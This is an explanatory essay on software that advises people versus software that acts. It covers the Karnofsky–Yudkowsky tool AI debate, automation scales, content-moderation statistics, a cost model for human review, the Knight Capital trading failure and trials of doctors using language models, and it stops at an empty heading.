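# Software that reports results to people and software that acts

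## Reporting a result and acting on it

Some software reports its results to a person, and some acts on them directly. A route planner such as Google Maps and the navigation unit of a self-driving car may compute the same route from the same map. The planner shows the route to a driver, who can follow, change or ignore it, while the self-driving car steers along the route itself. This difference matters to engineers and to people who worry about very capable AI because it determines whether a person decides what to do with the result.

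Software like the route planner is an *advisory system*, which reports an answer or a recommendation and leaves the action to a person. Writers on AI usually call such a system "tool AI". An *agent* chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out without a person approving each one. The *last step* is the move from a recommendation to an action in the world, and the *human check* is a person's review of the recommendation before that step.

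### Two programs with different endings

The argument about tool AI began with Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In May and June 2011 Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) debated by telephone and email whether the Singularity Institute, a small organisation working on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people, was doing useful work. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer, thought it was. In May 2012 Karnofsky made his doubts public in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, the post that made the distinction widely known. (The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, dates the post a year too late, and adds that someone had probably proposed the idea before.)

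The post describes two programs, a tool and an agent, that both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given a body of data. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including the best action, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions would also score well, while the agent carries out the best action. Programmers can build either version wherever they can separate the calculation from the step that follows it, which Karnofsky thought was possible in nearly all existing software.

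An email of 18 May 2011 had already spelled out the calculation in pseudocode, a sketch of a program that no computer could run as it stands. Slightly simplified, and with the agent's ending set beside Karnofsky's own, it looks like this:

```
goal = interpret(request)
best_score = minus infinity

for each action in list_of_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = rate(outcome, goal)
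    if score > best_score:
        best_score = score
        best_action = action

last line, advisory system:   report(best_action)
last line, agent:             execute(best_action)
```

Suppose a driver asks for the quickest way to the airport. The first line turns the request into a scoring rule that favours shorter journeys. The loop then takes the possible routes one at a time. For each, `predict` estimates the journey time from map and traffic data, giving 41 minutes by the ring road, 34 through the centre and 38 along the coast. `rate` converts the time into a score, and the comparison keeps the best route so far, which is first the ring road and then the route through the centre. So far nothing has changed outside the computer. `report` then displays the chosen route, whereas `execute` sets the car moving. In Karnofsky's version, `report` also breaks the recommendation into parts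 and shows what to expect at different times and under different assumptions.

Karnofsky wrote that only one of these functions, prediction, would need to go beyond what people and computers could already do. When he asked Tallinn which of them worried him, Tallinn also named prediction.

The sketch fits a route planner better than a car. It runs once, with its data and list of actions fixed before the loop starts. A moving car that meets a closed lane or a pedestrian has to take new readings and calculate again. A program that calls `execute` therefore tends to need a second, larger loop, in which the result of each action becomes data for choosing the next. Within a single pass, the two versions still differ only in the last line.

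Karnofsky had sent Tallinn a two-line program five days before the pseudocode. It takes the data and one hypothetical action, predicts the outcome and prints the prediction. A driver could use it to predict how long the coast road would take, but would have to compare the routes without its help. Both programs are advisory systems, but the two-line program leaves the person much more work.

### Stages and degrees of automation

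Engineers who study how people work with machines had a framework for this a decade earlier. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide any task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent. Karnofsky's two-line program stops after the analysis. The longer program also chooses an action and, with `execute` as its last line, carries it out.

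Designers can automate a later stage without automating the earlier ones. A lift, for example, automates the action almost completely but leaves the choice of floor to the passenger. Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. They warned that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them.

Many arrangements lie between a machine that only advises and one that ignores its user. They are usually described with a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank developed earlier, which is also used in the 2000 model for the stages of choosing and acting.

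| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Accepting or rejecting it, and acting |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Acts after a set delay | A veto before the delay runs out |
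| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Learning of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if the program so determines | Possibly nothing |
| 10 | Acts and disregards the person | Nothing |

*How does navigation system behavior influence human behavior?* uses the same scale for navigation devices, with the human deciding and acting at one end and the system doing both at the other.

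Levels 2 to 4 are advisory systems, and from level 7 upwards the software is clearly acting on its own. Levels 5 and 6 are harder to classify. At level 5 the software carries out the action, but only after someone agrees. Level 6 can look almost identical on the screen, with the same proposal and a button beside it, but the software goes ahead unless someone objects, so it can act while the person is away.

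### Language models, agents and the role of the user

Most current discussion concerns software built around language models. A language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage will continue. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and give the kind of answers that human raters prefer. Its output is still text, so a chatbot that explains a tax rule or suggests a diagnosis is an advisory system.

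*Reinforcement learning* is training that strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, so the system learns from the results of its own actions. A chess program can learn this way from wins and losses, without anyone labelling the good moves. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines it more exactly as learning to maximise expected total future reward, with distant rewards counting for less than near ones. Developers also use this method to train language models.

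An AI agent connects a model to software that carries out the model's commands, such as opening a web page, running a piece of code or clicking a button. The software returns each result to the model, which then produces the next command. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and take actions in an environment. Other definitions are stricter. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) finds general agreement that agency means acting independently, making decisions and influencing the environment in pursuit of goals, but disagreement about how much intention and autonomy this takes. Recent definitions often add that an agent can split a complex task into smaller ones and complete them with little supervision. Developers call the browser or code runner an agent uses its "tools", which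 is confusing because this usage is unrelated to the term "tool AI".

Feng and colleagues rank agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. To show that the ranking does not depend on ability, they describe one imaginary agent with the user in each of the five roles. The model, the software and the request stay the same. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

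A user who acts as an operator plans and runs the project, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on demand and completes lines of code. A collaborator divides the work with the agent, perhaps handing over the reading and keeping the data analysis, and can take over the agent's share at any time. A consultant no longer controls the work directly. The agent plans and does the research, asks the consultant which literature deserves a closer look, and accepts comments, pauses and requests for changes. The agent contacts an approver only when it needs a password, meets an obstacle it cannot get past or needs approval for something consequential. An observer receives a finished report and can read an activity log or use an emergency off-switch, but cannot steer the agent.

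"Approval" covers fewer actions here than on the older ten-level scale, where a person at level 5 agrees to every action. The 2025 approver sees only some actions, and the agent chooses which ones unless the user has listed in advance what needs approval. Feng and colleagues consider how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential an open question.

The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as the developer's decision. A very capable agent can stop and ask before each move, while one that can only call a calculator can run all day unwatched. This definition seems right as far as it goes, and it means that greater capability does not by itself remove the human check. The paper's proposed test of autonomy fits the definition less well. The agent starts a set of tasks with no help, user involvement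 is added until it reaches a required success rate, and the help it needed determines its autonomy level. An agent designed to work alone but too weak to pass would be rated less autonomous than its developers made it, so the test is closer to measuring how much autonomy an agent can handle than how much it has.

### Two meanings of "tool"

Karnofsky called Google Maps a tool for two separate reasons. It cannot act on the route it displays, so someone else does the driving, and it has no overarching "want", or goal of its own, that could give it a reason to trick the user.

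Later writers have often used only one of the two criteria, drive or the power to act, to distinguish agents from tools. In the discussion thread *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"?*, one participant proposed that an agent has its own goals, whereas someone else sets the goals of a tool. Another answered that both form plans but only the agent carries them out, so you tell an agent "Take me to my house" and ask a tool for the quickest route there. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* uses the power to act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses drive, and argues that AIs tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective. The wiki entry on tool AI at LessWrong, the forum where Karnofsky published his post, combines the two criteria, contrasting a tool with an agent that has "its own action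 and goal-seeking behavior".

Bengio and colleagues distinguish having a goal from being able to act on it. They treat agency as a matter of degree along three dimensions: affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others) and intelligence. A person with locked-in syndrome, conscious but paralysed, has no affordances in their sense but may still want many things. Their software example of goal-directedness is a chess program, which prefers winning to losing. If such a program only prints its moves on a screen, it has a goal but cannot move the pieces itself.

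Software that acts without preferring any outcome is just as ordinary. At the entrance to a car park, a camera and a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) read number plates, and a motor lifts the barrier for any plate on a list, without anyone's approval. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a classifier that has learned only to give accurate probabilities doesn't prefer any outcome. The rule that controls the motor doesn't compare outcomes either.

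It is harder to say whether Karnofsky's own pseudocode is free of goals, since it contains a scoring rule and a search for the highest score. Tallinn argued at the time that an *oracle*, a hypothetical very capable AI confined to answering questions, might implicitly be maximising the probability that its answer is true, and that nearly every AI system has some component explicitly designed to maximise something. Karnofsky replied that he had heard this argument repeatedly and that it made sense to him only for programs designed to rewrite their own code or collect their own data.

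Bengio and colleagues argue that a system pursuing a goal needs a lasting internal state to keep track of it. This gives Karnofsky some support, because the scoring rule in the pseudocode lasts for only a single request. The support is weaker for language models. On the same account, learning to model human text gives a model no goals, but later training on instructions and human ratings typically does, and even a model without that training can work towards a goal if the input text describes one. A chatbot connected only to a screen may therefore be a tool in the first sense but not the second. An engineer can establish the first by checking what the software is connected to, but that check does not establish the second, which depends on what training has produced inside the model.

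## Why some software stops at a report and other software acts

Karnofsky also claimed that software that advises people is far more common than software that acts, and much of his case for advisory AI rested on this. Tallinn told him in June 2011 that the case would hold only if the first AI able to do every intellectual task was overwhelmingly likely to be an adviser. Karnofsky expected that it would be. In the Karnofsky and Tallinn emails, he wrote that "pretty much all software developed to date" already made predictions and suggestions for a human partner, and that people did not connect it to something that could act unless they were very confident this was safe. He thought that anyone who expected developers to build advanced AI differently should explain why.

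His 2012 post repeated the claim, citing Google Search, Apple's voice assistant Siri, the chess program Rybka and IBM's Watson as examples. Watson had answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily display its best candidate answers with a score for each.

### What most software does

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, gave counterexamples from ordinary machines. A computer reallocates its memory without a permission pop-up. A car adjusts its fuel mixture and applies its stability control without first suggesting either to the driver. Factory robots move their own arms rather than flashing lights on a worker's bracelet to suggest the movement. High-frequency trading programs buy and sell huge numbers of shares, placing their orders within microseconds.

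Yudkowsky thought people overestimate how much software consults them because they mainly notice the software that does. He thought software usually left people out because their advice took too many resources or improved the results too little. Programs that used human help mostly did so where people could still do something the software could not. His example was the theorem prover, a program that constructs mathematical proofs. A mathematician acts as its adviser, suggesting a route to the proof for the software to follow.

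Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagree partly because they are counting different things. Karnofsky's examples are products that someone opens to get an answer, while Yudkowsky's are mostly components that nobody opens. On an ordinary phone, the map application reports a route, while the operating system allocates memory, dims the screen and switches between mobile masts without the user's approval. A count would favour Yudkowsky if done by lines of code and Karnofsky if done by the programs people consult.

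Yudkowsky's literal claim about all software was right. His examples show that software often acts without waiting for a person, but they don't show that most software pursues goals. A memory allocator acts by fixed rules, much like the car park barrier. The trading program is the closest of his examples to an agent in the full sense, because it chooses orders based on their expected profit.

Karnofsky's proviso about safety also partly holds. Car makers tested stability control at length before they let it brake on its own, which is the order he described. He was less accurate about what people would want to automate. In May 2011 he told Tallinn that Google Maps would not drive anyone's car unless somebody connected the two, and that doing so was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Yudkowsky pointed out a year later that AI programmers were generally more interested in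 self-driving cars than in building another Google Maps.

In 2023, readers were still arguing over who had been right. In the forum discussion *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one participant judged both camps fairly wrong, because AI had become far more general than the tool camp expected but remained "extremely non-agentic". Another thought that developers were heading towards agents by default and that only coordination would stop them. The first participant's description fitted the chatbots of the time, but it fits less well now that developers give the same kind of model a browser and a code runner.

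### Content moderation as a measured case

Few industries publish how often their software acts alone, but large online platforms in the European Union have to. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to explain each decision to remove, hide or otherwise restrict what a user has posted, and to file the explanation in a public database. On 2 September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed about 3.8 billion explanations from 367 active platforms over the previous 180 days, with 43% of the decisions fully automated.

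That comes to about 1.6 billion decisions, or nine million a day, that software made and carried out. At thirty seconds each, checking them all would take about 9,500 moderators working eight hours a day, seven days a week.

The 43% is a rough figure because the platforms label their own decisions. The European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical guide to the database, lists three labels: fully automated, partially automated and not automated. A separate field records whether software detected the content. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares these labels with the periodic transparency reports that the same companies must publish. It covers the eight largest social media platforms and all 630 million statements they filed for the second half of 2025.

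The labels varied widely between platforms. TikTok marked 91% of its statements as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none that way, although their transparency reports described extensive automated moderation. Pinterest labelled 99% of its decisions partially automated but elsewhere reported very high levels of full automation. X labelled nearly all of its decisions as not automated, yet dated them to the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues considered implausible.

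These mismatches suggest that the database understates automation on the platforms concerned. Correcting the overall figure is harder because many statements are missing. Excluding advertisements, YouTube reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the database held only 170,000 of them. The eight social networks also account for only a small part of the total. Online marketplaces probably contribute a large share, since unsafe or prohibited products are among the most frequently reported violations. Even so, a practice that covers about two-fifths of several billion decisions is common.

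Platforms can work this way partly because they can restore a post. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about content or accounts in two years. That total doesn't separate software's mistakes from those of human moderators, but it does show that the human check now comes after the action. The platform acts, informs the user and reconsiders if the user objects, which resembles level 7 on the ten-level scale. This saves the platform a great deal of work but shifts some of it to people whose posts were wrongly removed, who have to notice the error and complain.

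### Reasons to stop at a report

There is a strong reason to limit software to reporting when a mistaken action could do permanent harm, because an appeal can't undo it. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of a model that sorts chemical structures into likely and unlikely drugs, after which doctors run the trials and decide what to give patients. A mistake in the model's list wastes some laboratory time, but nobody can withdraw a harmful dose once a patient has swallowed it.

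The user may also know things that the software does not. A driver may have promised to collect a child on the way, or may dislike a particular junction after dark. Karnofsky stressed in his emails that a Google Maps user who sees that the route is wrong can insist on a certain road or enter a different destination, and the program calculates again. An advisory system lets its user supply such facts when a concrete proposal brings them to mind, whereas software that acts needs them beforehand.

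Some software stops at a report because it isn't connected to anything it could control. For most of the history of route planning, cars had no interface through which a program could steer. A hospital's diagnostic software may likewise have no link to the pharmacy. The limit in such cases isn't a deliberate precaution, though it looks like one, and it can end when somebody builds the connection.

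Liability also gives companies a reason to stop at a report. A company that sells recommendations can usually argue that the doctor, pilot or accountant who followed one made the decision. This argument is much harder to defend when the product carried out the action itself. Companies have this incentive whether or not the professional can judge the recommendation, so leaving the last step to a person doesn't by itself show that anyone expects that person to catch mistakes.

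The remaining reason is that people often cannot state what they want precisely enough for a machine to pursue it. *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (Anthony Gorry and Michael Scott Morton, 1971) built a theory of business computing on this difficulty. Following the economist Herbert Simon, it split a decision into three phases: noticing a problem, devising possible responses and choosing one. It called a decision structured if people understand all three phases well enough to write down a procedure for them, unstructured if they understand none, and semi-structured if they understand only some.

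A firm could leave structured decisions, such as processing orders, entirely to a computer. For the rest, Gorry and Scott Morton proposed what they called decision support systems, in which the computer supplies analysis and a manager decides. Planning a research programme is an unstructured decision, because the managers can't list all the options and may not agree on what counts as success. A decision could also become structured over time. Reordering stock once depended on an experienced manager's judgement, but it became a calculation after researchers worked out formulas for it.

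Language models complicate this scheme because they can produce a research plan or a merger proposal even when nobody has written down a procedure. Structure no longer limits what software can attempt, but it still matters for checking the result. If nobody has specified what a good plan looks like, a test program or a hurried reviewer has little to compare the answer with.

Some software can choose each time whether to stop at a report or act. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, describes LookOut, a program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. LookOut could then do nothing, ask whether the user wanted help, or open the calendar and fill in a draft appointment.

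Horvitz assigned a value to each combination of what the program did and what the user wanted. An unwanted calendar window is annoying, a missed chance to help leaves the user with a little extra work, and a question interrupts. From these values he derived two thresholds for the probability that the user wants help. LookOut should stay silent below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act above the upper one. The thresholds vary with circumstances, since an unexpected window bothers a busy person more. The same program could therefore advise the user about one email and act on the next.

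### When a check is worth its cost

The same reasoning applies to a person who reviews recommendations before software carries them out. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a program recommends paying suppliers' invoices early to earn a discount, and a clerk can look at each invoice first. Let:

- *p* be the chance that the recommendation is right;
- *B* be the gain from a right payment, here 10 euros of discount;
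- *L* be the loss from a wrong one, here 1,000 euros sent to a fraudster;
- *c* be the cost of the clerk's check, here 2 euros;
- *q* be the share of wrong recommendations that the clerk catches, here 80%;
- *r* be the share of right ones that the clerk mistakenly rejects, here 5%.

A payment that the clerk stops is worth zero. The average value of one recommendation is then:

```
without a check:   p*B - (1-p)*L
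with a check:      p*(1-r)*B - (1-p)*(1-q)*L - c
```

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that acting unchecked is better when

```
c + p*r*B  >  (1-p)*q*L
```

The left side is the cost of the check, in the clerk's time and in discounts lost to mistaken refusals, and the right side is the loss the check prevents. The two sides are equal at the break-even error rate, (*c* + *rB*) / (*qL* + *rB*), which with these numbers is 2.5 / 800.5, or about 0.31%. If the program is wrong on more than about one in 320 invoices, employing the clerk saves money.

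A person can also ignore the program, which is worth zero and corresponds to LookOut doing nothing. The table also shows the error rate at which each way of using the program becomes worse than ignoring it.

| Loss from a wrong action | Errors caught | Acting unchecked beats checking below | Acting unchecked is worse than nothing above | Checking is worse than nothing above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
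| 1,000 | 80% | 0.31% | 0.99% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 80% | 0.003% | 0.01% | 0.037% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 1.25% | 0.99% | 0.93% |

With a loss of 1,000 and a careful clerk, the best policy is to let the program act if its error rate is below 0.31%, have the clerk check its work between 0.31% and 3.6%, and not use it above 3.6%. Raising the loss to 100,000 lowers every threshold about a hundredfold. A program that errs once in a thousand cases is then not worth using even with the clerk, who still misses a fifth of the errors.

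Having the careless clerk in the last row check the program's work is not the best choice at any error rate. Below 0.99%, it is better to act unchecked, and above 0.99%, it is better not to use the program. The break-even rate between acting and checking rises to 1.25%, but by then both policies lose money. A firm might still keep the check for liability or reassurance. Because the result depends so heavily on *q*, the case for a human check needs evidence about how many errors real reviewers catch.

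The formula also shows why a platform might tolerate error rates that would ruin the firm with the invoices. Trujillo and colleagues list TikTok's own figure for the precision of its automated moderation, the share of flagged items that broke the rules, as 97.6%, which leaves 2.4% wrongly flagged. With the other numbers unchanged, acting unchecked is better than checking as long as the loss from a wrong removal is less than about 130, or thirteen times the gain from a right one. This may well be true for a holiday video that a user can have restored. It is less plausible for an account on which someone's income depends, and an average over all removals hides the difference.

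The calculation assumes that the burden of the check is fixed, although it depends on what is lost while everyone waits. It also treats each error as a separate accident that does a known amount of harm, although a fault in a program can repeat the same error many thousands of times.

### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern's argument about speed starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about computers that applies to any process with several steps. Speeding up one step helps less and less, because the other steps take up a growing share of the total time. If a step that takes a fraction *f* of the original time becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 - *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster.

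Suppose a computer takes 10 minutes to produce a recommendation and a person takes 5 minutes to review it. A computer ten times as fast finishes in 1 minute, which cuts the total from 15 minutes to 6 and makes the whole process only two and a half times as fast. Review's share of the total time rises from a third to five-sixths. Even an infinitely fast computer would leave the 5 minutes of review, so speeding up the computer can make the process at most three times as fast.

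Gwern points out that if a human reviewer accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, better software can make the firm at most twice as fast, and its rivals may have no reviewer. The gain from removing the reviewer therefore grows as the software improves. Gwern concludes that this gain can eventually justify a replacement that is worse than the person in many respects, provided it is much faster or cheaper.

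The arithmetic is correct for the time one decision takes, but a firm that cares about the number of decisions per day can add reviewers. In the example above, the fast computer produces 60 recommendations an hour and one reviewer can handle 12, so five reviewers working in parallel would keep up. Each recommendation would still wait 5 minutes, which hardly matters for a mortgage application that takes weeks anyway. In such work the cost of review is wages, so the comparison again depends on *c* in the formula. Review limits the number of decisions where reviewers are scarce. Gwern mentions the US Air Force, which found it extremely difficult to recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones.

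Speed matters most when an answer loses its value before a person can read it. A price difference between two exchanges may last microseconds, and a skidding car leaves its driver well under a second to react. Stability control that only advised the driver would not work, because the car would be off the road before the driver had read the advice.

Gwern also argues that customers want results more than advice. People who ask for directions want to be at their destination, preferably without driving, and investors would rather have the profit than excellent advice on which share to buy. On this view, people accept a report only until something better is available. That seems true of errands but not of some other decisions, since many people enjoy choosing a holiday and few would want a machine to pick their surgeon without asking. Gwern allows that unusual situations, regulation and the fear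 of rare disasters, such as many copies of a system failing together, may slow or stop the move to agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

### Knight Capital and the controls on automated trading

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault that lasted about 45 minutes. Gwern doesn't find this surprising, because a high-frequency trading firm couldn't be profitable with many people in the loop, and without them a fault is hard to find before the losses mount. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock markets, investigated, and its findings support only part of that explanation.

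Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its programs, called SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg from sending more small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

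In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran SMARS, to prepare for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. A technician forgot to copy the code to the eighth, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting in each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending customers' orders after they had been filled.

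Only 212 customer orders reached the faulty server, but SMARS turned them into millions of orders. These led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The trades also disturbed the market. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

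Knight's staff had chances to intervene. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its employees generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees saw an unusually large position building up in one account. Their main monitoring program relied entirely on people watching it. It raised no alarms and didn't display the limits it was supposed to help enforce, so the viewer had to know them already. The program also fell behind when trading was heavy.

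The engineers then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which switched on Power Peg there as well.

In one sense, the loss resulted from removing the human check, because a person placing orders by hand could not have made 4 million unwanted trades in a morning. But a clerk who approved each customer order before it went to SMARS would have passed all 212 of them, because there was nothing wrong with them. The errors arose afterwards, when the program split the orders up. To catch them, a person would have had to approve the small orders one by one, and a firm that did this could not compete. The SEC identified an easier human check that would have worked, which was to have a second technician compare the eight servers after the installation.

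Knight's loss also shows a weakness in judging each action separately. The loss averaged about $115 per trade over 4 million trades, an amount that would rarely justify a review. But the trades had a single cause, and nothing in the system limited how often it could repeat the mistake. The SEC observed that the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event. For software that acts quickly, the loss *L* in the formula should therefore include all the losses it can cause before someone stops it.

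American regulators had already seen the need for such a limit. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and most of it took effect in July 2011, a year before the failure. The rule requires brokers to have controls that prevent erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. A broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight had some controls, but none that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the trading.

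Knight settled the case in October 2013, agreeing to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to examine how it developed software, how it responded to incidents and whether its capital limits automatically blocked orders. The lessons for other brokers in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a note by the law firm WilmerHale, included controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

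In November 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges and other central parts of the market to test their systems and report serious disruptions. The European Union went further and, since January 2018, has required firms that trade by algorithm to check orders automatically before sending them and to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once in an emergency. Under these rules the software can still place individual orders, while people set its limits in advance and can stop everything if the limits fail.

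## What a human check adds, and how it weakens with use

In the invoice example, the clerk's check was worth paying for only if the clerk caught enough of the program's errors. Researchers have measured what share of errors people catch, mostly among doctors who consult AI and recently among people who supervise coding agents. Most of the measured rates are well below the 80% assumed for the careful clerk.

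### What a useful check requires

A reviewer needs information that the program didn't use. A clerk who sees only the invoice the program read will probably make the same mistake, but one who phones the supplier about a changed bank account can discover a fraud that the invoice alone wouldn't reveal. A second technician at Knight Capital would have gained such information by comparing the servers.

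The reviewer also needs time and skill. A clerk with thirty seconds for each invoice won't phone anyone to check it. Some answers, such as a timetable in which no two lessons may clash, are much easier to check than to find, but recognising a wrong diagnosis takes much the same knowledge as making the right one.

Finally, the reviewer must be free to refuse. If a manager demands an explanation for every payment a clerk stops but none for those the clerk approves, the clerk will soon approve nearly everything. The EU's AI Act therefore requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to have authority as well as competence. The drawback is that reviewers with this authority can also reject good recommendations.

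### Pairs compared with their better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest review of these effects. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, the person saw the AI's output and made the final decision.

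On average, the pairs did better than people alone but worse than whichever member was better alone. To compare experiments with different scoring, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. The pairs beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, and fell short of the better member by 0.23, a small but statistically significant one.

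The average hides two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One set of experiments showed both patterns with the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
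| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that the person and the AI make their mistakes independently. On the hotel reviews, both are then right 40% of the time and both wrong 12%. In the remaining 48%, exactly one is right, and the result depends on whether the person trusts their own answer or the AI's.

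A person who always accepted the AI's answer would score 73%. A person deciding case by case would have to pick the right side in more than two-thirds of the disagreements to match that, but people working unaided judged barely more than half of the reviews correctly. The pairs' actual score corresponds to picking the right side about 60% of the time. For the bird photographs, the same assumption implies that exactly one of the two, the person or the AI, is right in 36% of cases. The participants needed to choose correctly in 61% of those cases to equal their unaided score, and their result corresponds to about 86%.

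A blurred photograph is hard for both the person and the system, so their mistakes are not independent and these percentages are only a guide. But they explain why giving the final say to a person who is less accurate than the system tends to lower the combined score. When the two disagree, the system is more likely to be right, unless something distinguishes that case from the others.

The type of task mattered too. Pairs showed a performance loss when people chose among fixed options and a gain, though not a statistically significant one, when they produced something open-ended such as a text or an image. About 85% of the results came from fixed-option tasks.

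Nearly all of these experiments used systems weaker than the language models that followed. As AI improves, a person working with AI should do worse than the AI alone on more tasks. Trials with doctors can test that prediction.

### Doctors with and without a language model

Goh and colleagues published the best-known early trial in 2024. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could consult GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as well as their usual references. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

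A second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 doctors five cases about treatment and further tests. *AI Consilium* (2026), a review of this research, notes that this time the doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but they took longer and did not do better than the model alone.

One explanation for the first result was that doctors had used the model as a search engine and hadn't engaged with its reasoning. *From Tool to Teammate* therefore tested software that built in this engagement. The doctor and a customised GPT model each assessed the case, and the model then summarised where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each point. The 70 clinicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not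 significantly different from either of the clinicians' scores with AI.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of what doctors do with advice. In the study, 46 doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. For each question, the doctor chose an answer, then saw the answer of a system called CORA and the medical texts it cited, and could change the original choice. CORA searched guidelines and textbooks, then used Llama-4 Scout, an openly available model, to write its answers.

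The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and 37 of the 46 improved. According to the published counts, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the doctors would have scored higher by copying its answers.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with GPT-4, 50 doctors | 74% | 76% | 16 points above doctors without AI |
| Diagnosis with a written synthesis, 70 clinicians | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
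| Skin disease with CORA, 46 doctors | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

All three trials used written cases, which suit a language model because someone has already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts. In a clinic, the doctor also has independent information from talking to and examining the patient, so a human check may be worth more there than these scores suggest. The CORA study also lacked a group that reconsidered its answers without advice, so some of the 12-point gain may come from the second look rather than the advice.

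MedPage Today (2026) reported on a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators had cleared for medical use. Doctors who used it on rheumatology cases worked faster but were no more accurate than those who didn't.

### Overruling good advice

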